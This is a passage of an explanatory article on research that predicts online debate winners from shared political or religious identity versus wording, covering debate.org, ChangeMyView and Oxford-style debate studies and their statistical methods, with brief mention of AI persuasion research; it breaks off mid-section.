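# Identity-matched arguments and AI persuasion: what debate-winner prediction studies show

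## The claim, the debate website and how a winner is predicted

An identity-matched argument is a persuasive message that fits who the reader is. The speaker may belong to the reader's party or church, or may have picked reasons that its members tend to care about. Campaigners and advertisers have long relied on such arguments. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, came to them later, by trying to predict who wins online debates.

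The claim is that who is speaking can matter more than how they put the argument. Much of the computational case for it goes back to a Cornell University study, *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*. In it, Durmus and Cardie (2018) found that politics or religion shared with a debater predicted a reader's verdict better than the debaters' wording did. Their data came from debate.org, a website where members of the public debated in writing and other users voted on the result. The finding does not by itself prove the claim, because a factor can predict a verdict well without causing it.

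### Speaker, message and audience

Research on persuasion usually separates the speaker, the message and the audience, and often the channel, such as television or a website. This division goes back at least to the 1940s, and the political scientist James Druckman thinks it is still the field's guiding theory. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, adopts a definition of persuasion as a successful, deliberate attempt to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person has some freedom to resist.

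The speaker and the audience can each affect persuasion on their own. Durmus (2021) collects examples from psychology in her doctoral dissertation, *Towards Understanding Persuasion in Computational Argumentation*. Listeners rated fast talkers as more credible without paying much attention to what they said. People with strong views on a controversial issue found evidence for their own side more convincing.

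How much each factor counts seems to depend on the topic and on how much effort people put into thinking about it. Druckman describes an experiment in which people saw mixtures of party cues and arguments about whether federal or local government should control environmental policy. Those who thought more about the issue followed the arguments, while those who thought less followed the party. On government health care, a more prominent issue, even the low-effort participants followed the arguments. The word "can" in the claim is therefore important, because no single ranking of speaker over message is likely to hold everywhere.

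Shared identity is hard to place in this scheme because it is a relation between the speaker and the audience, and it takes more than one form. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes matching a message's content to the recipient from matching its source or setting. It reports that matching usually helps but sometimes backfires.

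A *speaker match* is a case where the speaker and the reader share a stated identity, such as a party, ideology or religion. For example, a churchgoer might get a leaflet about blood donation from a member of her own congregation. A stranger hands out the same leaflet at the railway station, so only the person giving it differs.

A *tailored argument* has content fitted to what is known about the reader, whoever the speaker is. A car salesman who notices two child seats in a customer's old car will talk about crash tests rather than acceleration, whether or not he has children himself.

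Politicians have long used both. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, gives Andrew Jackson's 1828 campaign as an example of the first, since party workers sought out voters who shared their partisanship to get them to the polls. Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign is an example of the second. His team used private polls to decide which of his positions to stress to each group, such as high-income voters or born-again Christians.

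Debate.org can provide evidence only about speaker match. Debaters finished writing before the votes came in, and every voter in a debate read the same text, so no debater could tailor an argument to a particular voter.

The distinction matters for AI because a language model can easily produce both kinds of match. A human canvasser has one biography and needs time to rewrite a pitch, whereas a model can make the same case in a conservative or a liberal voice, and change the reasons for each reader, with almost no extra work. In experiments published in 2024, Matz, Teeny and colleagues got tailored messages from ChatGPT using only a single short prompt that named or described a psychological trait. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), a review by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, presents generative AI as a solution to two old difficulties, finding out what a person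 is like and then customising the message.

Esin Durmus, who led the debate.org studies, later turned to AI persuasion. According to her website, she finished her Cornell doctorate in May 2021 and became a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic in February 2023. She is the first author of Anthropic's *Measuring Model Persuasiveness*, published on 9 April 2024. In that study, people rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated it again. Arguments from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, shifted people's ratings about as much as arguments by human writers did. The researchers varied the model and the style of prompt but did not adapt the arguments to individual readers, so the study does not show how identity affects persuasion.

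### The website and its ballots

Each debate on debate.org had a claim, such as that preschool is a waste of time, and two debaters. The Pro debater argued for the claim and the Con debater argued against it. Debates had one to five rounds, and most had at least three. Each debater had one turn per round.

Any user of the site could then vote. Voters stated which side they had agreed with before the debate and which side they agreed with after it. They also compared the debaters in four categories, choosing the better one or a tie in each. A debater earned 3 points for more convincing arguments, 2 for the most reliable sources, 1 for better conduct, and 1 for better spelling and grammar. The site declared the debater with the higher total the winner.

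The ballot gives two measures of success. The *points verdict* is the debater to whom a voter awards more points, whether or not the voter's opinion changed. A *stance change* occurs when a voter reports agreeing with a different side after the debate than before it.

They can differ widely, as an invented vote shows. The voter starts out against the claim that cities should close their centres to private cars.

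| Question on the ballot | Voter's answer | Points to Pro | Points to Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with before the debate | Con | – | – |
| Agreed with after the debate | Pro | – | – |
| Better conduct | Con | 0 | 1 |
| Better spelling and grammar | Con | 0 | 1 |
| More convincing arguments | Pro | 3 | 0 |
| Most reliable sources | Con | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 4 |

Pro can change a voter's mind and still lose that voter's ballot by 4 points to 3. This happens when the voter gives Pro the points for convincing arguments but gives Con the three lesser categories, which are together worth more. A voter who agrees with Con both before and after the debate can also give Con all seven points, so the ballot records a win on points but no change of stance.

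In practice the two measures are related. Durmus and Cardie found that convincing arguments correlated more strongly than any other ballot category with both winning more points and convincing more voters. They used stance change for debates between people of different religious views and the points verdict for debates between liberals and conservatives.

Stance change is the closer of the two measures to persuasion as defined above, because a fair-minded voter can award points to someone they still think is wrong. But the "before" and "after" questions were on the same ballot, and voters seem to have answered both after the debate, so their "before" answers may have relied on memory. Anthropic avoided this problem by collecting the first rating before anyone saw an argument.

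The site attracted researchers because of its user profiles. Users could state their age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, religion, party and political ideology, or leave any of it out. The site's editors also kept a list of 48 controversial topics, which they called the "big issues", among them abortion, the death penalty, gay marriage and affirmative action. On each issue a user could choose Pro, Con, no opinion, undecided or "not saying". Voters could view the debaters' profiles to find out whether they shared an ideology with them, though any given voter may not have looked.

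*A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation on Online Debating* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) describes the released collection, which contains 78,376 debates from October 2007 to November 2017, with 199,210 votes, 606,102 comments and profile information for 45,348 users. The 2018 study used an earlier version with 67,315 debates.

These totals overstate the usable data a little. Many debates received no votes, and only around 21,000 received three or more. Most users also did not state a political ideology. Durmus counts 2,603 self-described conservatives and 1,900 self-described liberals, and a test of shared politics depends on these users. To predict the overall winners of debates, Durmus and Cardie dropped forfeited and very short debates, among others, which left 1,635.

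### How a prediction works

To predict a verdict, a researcher first turns each case into numbers called features. To predict individual votes, the researcher treats each voter in each debate as a case. *Linguistic features* describe the text, such as its length, its pronouns, or whether a debater thanks the opponent. Other features describe the people. For example, a feature might be 1 if the voter and the Pro debater share a political ideology and 0 if they do not.

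The debate.org studies feed these numbers into a logistic regression, a formula that converts a list of features into a probability. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

It then squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

probability that the voter picks Pro = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the probability is above one half, the prediction is Pro. Otherwise it is Con.

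In this example, the weights are invented and the constant is zero. Sharing an ideology with the Pro debater adds 1 to the sum, z, and every thousand words that Pro writes more than Con adds 0.3. For a liberal voter, a liberal Pro debater and two texts of equal length, z is 1 and the probability of a vote for Pro is about 0.73. If Con writes a thousand words more than Pro, z falls to 0.7 and the probability falls to about 0.67, so the prediction is still a vote for Pro.

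A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. Each weight describes an association. If longer texts win more often, length gets a positive weight, even if the real reason is that diligent debaters both write more and argue better. Durmus states explicitly that her findings are correlational and that she draws no causal conclusions from them.

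A model with enough features can fit the cases it has already seen almost perfectly and be useless on new ones. This is a risk here because some of the linguistic features count individual words and two- and three-word phrases, and there are a great many of these. Researchers therefore measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on held-out cases, which are not used to set the weights. For individual votes, Durmus and Cardie used five-fold cross-validation. They split the cases into five parts, fitted the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. They chose the type and strength of the penalty using a three-way split of the fitting data, so the test cases did not influence that choice either.

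An accuracy figure means little without a comparison, usually the *majority baseline*, which is the accuracy obtained by always predicting the more common outcome. If Con wins 57% of debates, a model that always predicts Con is right 57% of the time without reading anything. The baseline was close to this, at 57.23%, when Durmus and Cardie predicted the winners of whole debates, so a model with 60% accuracy would have been less than three points better than a constant guess. Baselines also differ from task to task, so comparing raw accuracies across tasks is risky.

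In a preliminary test for their 2018 study, Durmus and Cardie applied their procedure to an easier question, whether a user's positions on the big issues predict their ideology. They gave each issue four slots, for Pro, Con, no opinion and undecided, and marked the user's choice with a 1 and the others with a 0. With 48 issues, each user became a list of 192 zeros and ones. They left out anyone who had answered "not saying" on any issue. Among conservatives and liberals, always guessing "conservative" was right for 57.70% of users, and logistic regression was right for 92.43%. Among Christians and atheists, the baseline was right for 52.70% and the regression for 82.81%. Users' positions on the issues therefore predicted their political ideology well and their religious ideology less well.

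## What wording alone predicts about who wins

A prediction from shared identity is impressive only if it beats a prediction from the debaters' words. Researchers have tried to predict winners from wording in several collections of debates. Where guessing would be right about half the time, their models are mostly right 58% to 74% of the time. The wording cues that the models use vary a good deal between settings.

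### Two replies to the same post

The most studied collection comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and their reasons for it, and others argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster responds with the Greek letter delta and explains what changed. A delta is close to a stance change and comes from the person the reply addressed, whereas the voters on debate.org were onlookers. However, the forum's conditions favor persuasion because posters agree in advance that they may be wrong.

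Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, gathered more than 20,000 of these discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. They wanted to study how people phrase an argument rather than which argument they choose, so they compared replies that made similar points. They matched each reply that won a delta with the failed reply in the same discussion that had the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity as the number of different words that two replies shared, divided by the number of different words in the two together, ignoring very common words such as "the" and "of".

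In one pair, the post argued that careful drivers should be free to choose their own speed. One reply listed legal difficulties, such as how a court would decide who was reckless. The other, which won the delta, described coming up behind a car doing 40 mph on a highway where everyone else is doing 65.

Tan and colleagues fitted models on 3,456 pairs of replies to predict which reply in each pair had won, then tested them once on 807 later pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

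The most useful cues came from comparing the reply with the original post. One of them is the reply fraction:

reply fraction = (different words found in both the reply and the post) / (different words in the reply)

Winning replies had a lower reply fraction for content words (words other than stopwords), possibly because they brought in new information or a new angle. This result applies to replies that already resembled each other, so it does not show that changing the subject helps.

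Overlap features like these predicted the winner in 65.1% of the test pairs. A model that counted individual words was right in 59.6%, and one that used only reply length did about as well as the word-count model. Adding the other style features to the overlap features made little difference.

Because length was such a strong predictor, Tan and colleagues also tested their cues after cutting the longer reply to the length of the shorter one. The table shows results for some of these cues, with and without the cut.

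| Cue | Measure | Winning replies had | After the cut, winning replies had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | More | The same, by design |
| Shared content words | Reply fraction | Less | Less |
| Shared stopwords | Reply fraction | More | Less |
| Links | Number of web links | More | More |
| Emotional intensity | Average rating of the words, from calm ("librarian") to exciting ("terrorism") | Less | Less |
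| Definite articles | Share of all words | More | More |
| Positive words | Number | More | Fewer |
| Hedges | Number of expressions of uncertainty | More | No clear difference |
| Formatting | Italics, bullet lists, paragraphs | More | Not measurable |

The cut can remove much of a reply, so a cue that weakens in the last column may still be real. Fresh vocabulary, links and calm language remained predictive after the cut, so they reflect more than length. The overlap features still did about 14 points better than guessing.

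The order and number of replies also predicted who won. When at least ten people challenged a post, each of the first two was about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. This pattern also held for people taking part for the first time, which suggests it isn't just a result of experienced users arriving sooner. A little back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but a lot was associated with failure. Among challengers who replied five times, about one in 3,000 won a delta, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times did. Exchanges may run long because the poster isn't going to change their mind.

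### Scoring two short replies

The invented post "Schools should ban homework because children are tired in the evenings" illustrates how a few of these measures work.

The blunt reply is "Children are not tired because of homework. Schools should ban late screens, not homework."

The hedged reply is "Perhaps evenings are hard. But ten minutes of reading aloud helps a slow reader, and busy parents might never start that habit without a nudge from the teacher."

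| Feature | Blunt reply | Hedged reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 14 | 28 |
| Reply fraction, content words | 5 of 7, or 0.71 | 1 of 15, or 0.07 |
| Hedges | 0 | 2 ("perhaps", "might") |

The blunt reply reuses "children", "tired", "homework", "schools" and "ban" from the post, and adds only "late" and "screens". The hedged reply reuses "evenings" and adds fourteen content words. On all three features the hedged reply looks more like the replies that won deltas, so a model fitted to ChangeMyView would probably predict that it wins. Tan and colleagues would have excluded both replies because they fall below the study's 50-word minimum. None of the three features measures whether reading aloud helps slow readers.

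### Taking up the opponent's points

A challenger on ChangeMyView has to persuade the opponent, while the two teams in an Oxford-style debate try to persuade an audience. The American series Intelligence Squared polls its live audience before and after each debate, and the team whose share of the vote grows more wins. This method accounts for the audience's starting opinions, unlike a points verdict on debate.org.

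Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied 108 of these debates. Each began with prepared opening statements, went on to an open discussion, and ended with short closing remarks. The researchers first looked for each team's talking points, which they defined as words that one team used much more than the other in its opening statements. If a word makes up a share p of one team's words and a share q of the other's, the difference between the teams is

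log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

Zhang and colleagues smoothed the shares so that a word used only once or twice would not look decisive, then scored each word by dividing the difference between the teams by its estimated uncertainty. The 20 words with the most extreme scores on each side became that team's talking points. In a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", the talking points included "debt", "boomer" and "college" for the team that agreed, and "economy" and "volunteer" for its opponents.

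Both teams used their own talking points less once the discussion began. The drop was slightly larger for eventual winners, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The result was clearer for words that first appeared during the discussion. When one team introduced such a word and the other used it at least twice, the researchers counted it as a discussion point that the other team had adopted. Each debate had only about ten of these points, and winners adopted more of them than losers did.

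Debaters who took up their opponents' discussion points mostly did so to attack them. Annotators read a sample of 50 discussion points and judged that the opponents challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7. They found 4 cases unclear and judged that the other 13 were not real discussion points, often because the two teams meant different things by the same word. In the millennials debate, one team called its generation "digital natives", and the other countered that people from Generation X had founded the companies that made millennials digital natives.

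These features predicted the winner in 63% of debates, or 65% when the procedure selected the most useful ones. Across the 105 debates that didn't end in a tie, 65% is about 68 correct predictions, compared with 52 or 53 from guessing. Audience laughter and applause predicted the winner in 60% of debates. The number of words each team spoke did no better than chance, although length was one of the strongest cues on ChangeMyView. This is probably because a moderator and fixed speaking times leave little room for a keener or better-informed team to say more.

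### Strong material and good style

All the cues so far could simply reflect one side having better arguments. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate such cues from the strength of the arguments, using 118 debates from the same series. In their example, the execution of innocent people is a good topic for opponents of the death penalty, however they phrase it, and the details of a brutal murder are a good topic for supporters.

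Nobody had labelled the topics as strong or weak, so the model had to infer this. It worked roughly as follows.

1. A program divided each transcript into stretches on a single topic, with about 14 topics per debate.
2. Each topic got a provisional label for each side, strong or weak. The initial guess was that a topic is strong for the side that uses it more.
3. The model counted linguistic features separately for strong and weak topics. Three uses of "you" while discussing a strong topic, for instance, added three to a feature for "you" in strong topics.
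4. The computer then alternated between adjusting the weights of the features and revising the labels, looking for the combination that best fitted the known results.
5. For a new debate, it found the labels most favourable to each side and predicted a win for the side with the higher resulting score.

The model predicted the winner correctly in 73.7% of debates when it used both topic strength and linguistic features. A standard classifier with the same linguistic features but no topic strength was correct in 66.1%. Both feature sets included applause and laughter, and without these, accuracy fell to 72.0% and 65.3%.

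The 7.6-point gap amounts to nine debates and depends somewhat on step 2. With random initial labels, the model was 67.8% accurate and predicted only two more debates correctly than the model without topic strength. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the ways of setting the initial labels, but a real difference would be hard to detect with so few debates.

Human readers provide better support. Three annotators who did not know the results judged the topics in 20 of the debates. Among the topics that made sense to them, they rated 44.4% as strong for the eventual winner and 30.1% as strong for the loser. They often disagreed about individual topics, but each found more strong topics on the winning side.

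Content and style are therefore distinct but correlated. Speakers on strong topics used more concrete and formal words and said "we" more often, while speakers on weak topics said "you" more and used more emotionally intense words. A model given only style may be detecting the quality of the content. "Strong" here means effective with this audience, not necessarily true or logically sound. The model that rated the topics classed about a third of them as strong for both sides. In a debate on admitting Syrian refugees, for example, one team said that most of the Syrians its organisation had resettled found work within six months, and the other said that resettling a family in America costs about 13 times as much as resettling it near home.

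### Concession, empathy and stories

More recent work looks at argument strategies, which word lists capture badly. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) had a language model label ChangeMyView replies for ten strategies, then fitted a logistic regression to predict deltas. Conceding and compromising had the largest positive weight (+0.86), followed by building empathy and rapport (+0.39). Deflecting attention (−0.48) and challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) had negative weights, as did logical reasoning and evidence, though theirs was small (−0.16).

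This seems to contradict the finding that winners of Oxford-style debates attack their opponents' points, but both can be right because the judges differ. An audience may enjoy hearing a speaker attack someone else's argument, but the person who made the argument probably doesn't.

There is some reason to doubt the negative weight for logic. Freeborn and colleagues note that humans checked few of the labels, and that the label for logic may cover replies that mention evidence without using it well. Timing is also a problem, because a challenger may concede a point in response to a poster who has already begun to yield. The concession would then be partly a result of progress in persuading the poster.

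Earlier analyses of ChangeMyView found at most a weak link between storytelling and deltas, but Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, found a clearer one. They scored how story-like each of about 963,000 comments was, instead of sorting them into stories and non-stories. After controlling for comment length and differences between users, a rise of one standard deviation in the story score was associated with 57% higher odds of a delta. For a typical comment, that would mean a rise from about a 1.1% chance of winning a delta to roughly 1.8%. The most important feature was curiosity, the sense that the writer is holding back a detail about something that happened.

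Words can also signal that the writer and the reader are alike. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) used classifiers to detect social signals in political and social discussions on ChangeMyView. Compared with other replies, those that won a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity, as in "I'm glad to know we agree on this." A text-only model may therefore pick up a little of the similarity that speaker match captures, even on a forum where most people are strangers. Replies by three older language models, including GPT-3.5, expressed both signals less often than winning human replies did, but nearly all of them expressed trust in the poster. Crowdworkers still judged GPT-3.5's reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of comparisons, though they were guessing how someone else would react.

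All three of these 2026 studies reused the discussions that Tan and colleagues collected. They describe the old data in more detail but do not test whether the cues hold on newer posts or elsewhere.

### Different readers, different arguments

The studies above look for cues that work on readers in general. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) asked whether the best style depends on the reader. They gave 637 online workers a short personality test of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Participants used a slider to mark their opinion on an issue such as gun control, read a short text, and then marked their opinion again. The text was a factual forum reply, an emotional forum reply, or a balanced professional summary of both sides.

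The balanced summaries moved people most. Among participants who began without an extreme view, the average shift was 0.62 points after a summary, 0.39 after a factual reply and 0.37 after an emotional one. Across all participants, the effects of factual and emotional replies did not differ significantly.

Personality improved prediction, mainly for the emotional replies. Lukin and colleagues trained a model to classify each response as a large shift one way, a large shift the other way, or little change. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Adding the five personality traits raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional replies, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones, and from 0.51 to 0.52 for the summaries. Accuracy for emotional replies rose less, from 53% to 56%.

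These scores show that personality helps predict whose opinion will shift, but they do not show which people a given style suits. The paper's abstract reports that conscientious, open and agreeable people were more convinced by emotional arguments, while its introduction pairs agreeable people with factual ones. The paper is therefore weak evidence for any particular rule about tailoring arguments, though it is a good reason to doubt that one style is best for everybody.

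### Why a cue is not a recipe

Suppose the writer of the blunt reply about homework learns that longer replies win more deltas, and adds: "I really do think that it is as simple as that, and I have thought so for a very long time." The reply is now 35 words, longer than the hedged one. Its reply fraction also improves, because the new words do not come from the post. A model would raise its estimate of the reply's chances, but the added sentence gives the poster no new reason to change their mind.

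Longer replies were more likely to earn deltas, but their writers were not trying to game a model. The extra length may have reflected knowledge or diligence, which padding does not add. Length should be an even weaker sign of these qualities in a language model's writing, because a model can produce a thousand fluent words with almost no effort. Adding real information might have a different effect from adding words.

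Cutting replies to the same length shows which cues predict the winner apart from length, but the poster had read the full reply before deciding, so it does not settle whether length itself persuades. Testing that would require giving randomly chosen readers longer and shorter versions of the same argument. None of the studies here did that, and Tan and colleagues explicitly make no causal claims for their cues. The same problem applies to determining whether shared identity persuades.

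The wording cues that predict a winner can differ between collections of arguments. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of 55 measures in 15 groups, including evidence, politeness, emotion and urgency, and applied it to four collections. Connectives and other signs of logical structure were among the strongest cues in a collection where crowdworkers had picked the more convincing of two arguments. In the other three collections, including ChangeMyView, their effect was indistinguishable from zero. Predictions using the full catalogue were 77.5% accurate on the crowdworkers' choices, where much of the contribution from surface style was due to length. They were 58.5% accurate on ChangeMyView, where always guessing the same answer would have scored about 52%.

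Gong and colleagues regard this as a limit on text-based prediction in general, not just on their own catalogue. A reader's existing attitudes, the speaker's reputation and the relationship between reader and speaker affect persuasion, and a model cannot recover them from the text.

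## Predicting a reader's verdict from shared politics or religion

A model that receives only the text of a debate cannot distinguish between readers. Durmus and Cardie therefore also gave their models information about the voters. They predicted which debater each individual voter would favour, and tested whether the information about the voter was a better predictor than the debate's wording.

### Two tasks with different voters

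Durmus and Cardie set up one task for religion and one for politics. In both, they chose debates between people with different ideologies and kept only the voters who shared one debater's ideology. For example, they would exclude an agnostic's vote on a debate between an atheist and a Christian.

| | Religion task | Politics task |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Different religious ideologies, such as an atheist and a Christian | One conservative and one liberal |
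| Voters | Only those whose stance changed | All, whether or not their stance changed |
| What the model predicts | Which debater convinced the voter | Which debater got more points from the voter |

The religion task is much stricter about which readers it includes. It excludes a Christian who agreed with the Christian debater before and after the debate, while the politics task includes a liberal who agreed with the liberal debater throughout. If she also gives that debater more points, she counts as evidence that shared ideology predicts a reader's verdict.

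Durmus and Cardie expected voters to favour the debater who shared their ideology, especially in debates about religion or politics. They ran each task on debates in the website's matching category, Politics or Religion, and again on debates about all topics, including music, health and the arts. The Religion category contained debates such as "Religious theories should not be taught in school".

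### Measuring how alike two users are

The simplest feature is the one-or-zero indicator for speaker match. Every voter matches exactly one debater, so the only useful rule a model can learn from this indicator alone is to pick the matching debater. The model's accuracy is unusually easy to interpret because it is essentially the share of voters who sided with their matching debater.

Opinion similarity uses more detail. It compares the voter's list of zeros and ones for the big issues with each debater's list:

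cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A computer gets a · b by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The length of a list, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Here is an invented example with three issues. The slots stand for Pro, Con, no opinion and undecided, in that order.

| Issue | Voter | Pro debater | Con debater |
|---|---|---|---|
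| Abortion | Pro (1 0 0 0) | Pro (1 0 0 0) | Con (0 1 0 0) |
| Death penalty | Con (0 1 0 0) | Con (0 1 0 0) | Pro (1 0 0 0) |
| Gay marriage | Undecided (0 0 0 1) | Pro (1 0 0 0) | Undecided (0 0 0 1) |

The voter and the Pro debater have a 1 in the same slot on two issues, so a · b is 2. Each list contains three 1s, so its vector length is √3. The cosine similarity is 2 / (√3 × √3), or 0.67. The voter and the Con debater match only on gay marriage, where both are undecided, so their similarity is 0.33. With this coding, cosine similarity is the share of issues on which two people gave the same answer.

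Under this measure, an undecided voter is no closer to a supporter of gay marriage than an opponent is, while two undecided voters count as agreeing. Every issue also has equal weight, so in a debate about gun control, a shared view on homeschooling counts as much as a shared view on gun rights.

### What the wording features covered

To study wording, Durmus and Cardie combined each debater's text from all rounds and measured the Pro and Con texts separately. They counted words, links, numbers, questions, exclamation marks, swear words and spelling mistakes. They looked for pronouns, modal verbs such as "should", politeness, and signs of evidence such as "according to". They also matched phrases to styles of argument, such as appeals to authority, contrasts and rhetorical questions.

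One of the more useful features was connotation, the positive or negative associations of words that may look neutral. For example, a lexicon from Stony Brook University lists "volunteer" and "nurse" among verbs with positive connotations, "cough" and "overcharge" among negative ones, and "send" and "arrive" among neutral ones.

Except for a check for phrases like "my opponent", these features don't measure how one debater responded to the other. Such measures were useful on ChangeMyView and in Oxford-style debates, so the 2018 study may have underestimated what wording can predict.

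### The results

The table gives the accuracy of the best models of each kind. "User features" are speaker match and opinion similarity.

| Task and debates | Majority baseline | Best user features | Best linguistic features | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion task, Religion debates | 56.10% | 65.37% (match) | 65.37% (pronouns and connotation) | 66.42% |
| Religion task, all topics | 57.31% | 62.97% (match and opinion similarity) | 61.01% (length) | 65.74% |
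| Politics task, Politics debates | 50.91% | 80.40% (match) | 59.60% (11 features) | 81.81% |
| Politics task, all topics | 51.75% | 73.96% (opinion similarity) | 56.88% (length) | 75.20% |

In Politics debates, about four in five voters gave more points to the debater who shared their ideology. This match predicted voters' verdicts better than the best set of linguistic features did, by almost 21 points. The result is the strongest support for the study's conclusion that prior beliefs matter more than language.

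The large gap, however, concerns how voters awarded points. Among voters who changed their minds in Religion debates, the match between voter and debater predicted the result as well as the debaters' wording did. Across all topics, the user features led by only two points. Durmus and Cardie call it "very likely" that people change their views in favour of a debater who shares their religion, but the figure is about two in three. The religion task is more relevant to claims about persuasion because everyone in it reported a change of stance.

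The two tasks differ in the kind of ideology as well as in the outcome, so the results don't establish that identity affects scoring but not changes of mind. Political labels may be more informative than religious ones, since they track users' positions on the big issues more closely. Limiting the politics task to voters who changed their minds would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include that version.

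A high match rate does not prove that shared ideology influenced the verdict. In the politics task, many voters may have agreed with the like-minded debater before reading anything. The rate can also rise because one group of voters is larger than the other. Suppose that 70% of voters are atheists, and that atheist debaters argue better and win over 70% of atheist and religious voters alike. Then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of voters side with the debater who matches them, even though religion does not influence anyone's verdict.

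Uneven numbers of conservatives and liberals probably can't explain the result for Politics debates. About 58% of the site's self-described conservatives and liberals are conservative. If voters split the same way, the match rate would be only about 58% even if conservative debaters won every vote, which is far below 80%.

The results supported both hypotheses about topics. User features improved on the baseline by 29 points in Politics debates and 22 points across all topics. For the religion task, the improvements were 9 points in Religion debates and 6 points across all topics. The runs on all topics include the political or religious debates, so the difference between related and unrelated topics is probably larger than these figures show.

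Opinion similarity also did nearly as well as speaker match in Politics debates, at 80.00%. It was the best user feature for the politics task across all topics, though Durmus and Cardie do not report a separate result for speaker match there. A shared label may therefore predict the verdict largely because it indicates shared opinions. If so, adopting people's label without the opinions behind it might do little to persuade them.

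### What happened when the models used both

Combining user and linguistic features gave the best result in all four rows, but the gains over user features alone were only one to three percentage points. In Religion debates, adding connotation to speaker match raised accuracy from 65.37% to 66.42%. Adding pronouns as well lowered it to 64.37%.

A small gain from combining the two kinds of features does not show that they carry the same information. Suppose two unrelated yes-or-no signals are each right 65% of the time. Both are right in about 42% of cases and both are wrong in about 12%. They disagree in the other 46%, and since they are equally reliable, choosing between them is right half the time. The combined accuracy is 42% plus half of 46%, which is still 65%. The actual models use probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so they can do somewhat better, but a large gain was unlikely.

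Including user features also changed which linguistic features were useful. Pronouns no longer helped in Religion debates, and length no longer helped in Politics debates, although length alone had predicted 57.37% of those verdicts. In the politics task across all topics, politeness and modal verbs no longer improved predictions. One possible reason is that some linguistic features had been proxies for ideology. If liberal debaters wrote more and most voters in a set of debates were liberal, length would appear to win votes even if it had no effect on voters. Durmus and Cardie see these changes as a reason for studies of persuasive language to account for the reader's beliefs.

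### How much the samples can support

Small differences in the results deserve little weight. Durmus and Cardie do not report how many voters each task included, and the numbers may have been small. Their analysis of users' opinions, which left out anyone who had answered "not saying", covered only 740 conservatives and liberals and 1,501 atheists and Christians. If they applied the same filter to the prediction tasks, each case needed a voter and two debaters from these groups. With 500 voters, an accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so the tie in Religion debates is consistent with a small advantage for either side.

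The model selection method may also favour wording. The linguistic figure is the best result from many combinations of features, and a result picked this way tends to look better than it would on new data. Speaker match is a single feature, so luck can inflate its figure less. This matters little for Politics debates, where the gap is huge, but it could affect the tie.

Durmus notes that the website had no way to check what users said about themselves in their profiles. False or careless answers would usually make shared politics or religion look less predictive than it is. Durmus also notes that most participants appeared to be American, so the political results may not apply in countries where "liberal" and "conservative" divide people differently.

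### The limit on predictions from text

The comparison in the results table is also uneven because a model that receives only the debate text must make the same prediction for every voter in that debate. If five voters split three to two, the model can get at most three predictions right by choosing the majority side. Its accuracy on that debate therefore can't exceed 60%, no matter how well it analyzes the text.

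The text-only ceiling extends this calculation to the whole collection:

text-only ceiling = (votes for the more popular side, added up over all debates) / (all votes)

If the other debate in a tiny collection has only one voter, a text-only model can also predict that vote correctly, so its maximum accuracy is (3 + 1) / (5 + 1), or about 67%.

For Politics debates, Durmus and Cardie put the ceiling at 75.35%, which is the accuracy of a model that correctly predicts the majority vote in every debate. About a quarter of the votes therefore went against the majority in their own debate. Speaker match is more accurate than this ceiling, at 80.40%. This is strong evidence that different readers judged the same words differently, but it can't show that the words had little effect, since a well-written case might gain support from both camps and still leave them divided.

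The ceiling is much higher in Religion debates, at 92.86%. The religion task includes only voters who changed their minds, and there were few of these in any one debate. In data from the same website, Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Persuasion of the Undecided*, counted 2,642 cases of voters switching sides across 2,183 debates, or about 1.2 per debate. When a debate has only one such voter, there is nobody to disagree with, so the ceiling for that debate is automatically 100%. The higher ceiling therefore doesn't mean that voters in Religion debates agreed more.

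The same problem arises whenever a system has to make one decision for people who disagree. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that label online comments as toxic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models for one popular dataset had scored up to 0.95 against labels that merged several people's answers. Against each person's own opinion, even a classifier that reproduced every merged label would have scored only 0.73.

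Gordon and colleagues also tried to separate real disagreement from mistakes, using cases where the same person had answered the same question more than once. Durmus and Cardie did not. Some of the split votes on debate.org may have come from carelessness rather than differences in belief, and information about ideology would not help predict those votes.

### Comparing each model with what it could achieve

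One way to allow for the ceiling is to ask how far a model gets from the majority baseline towards the highest accuracy open to it:

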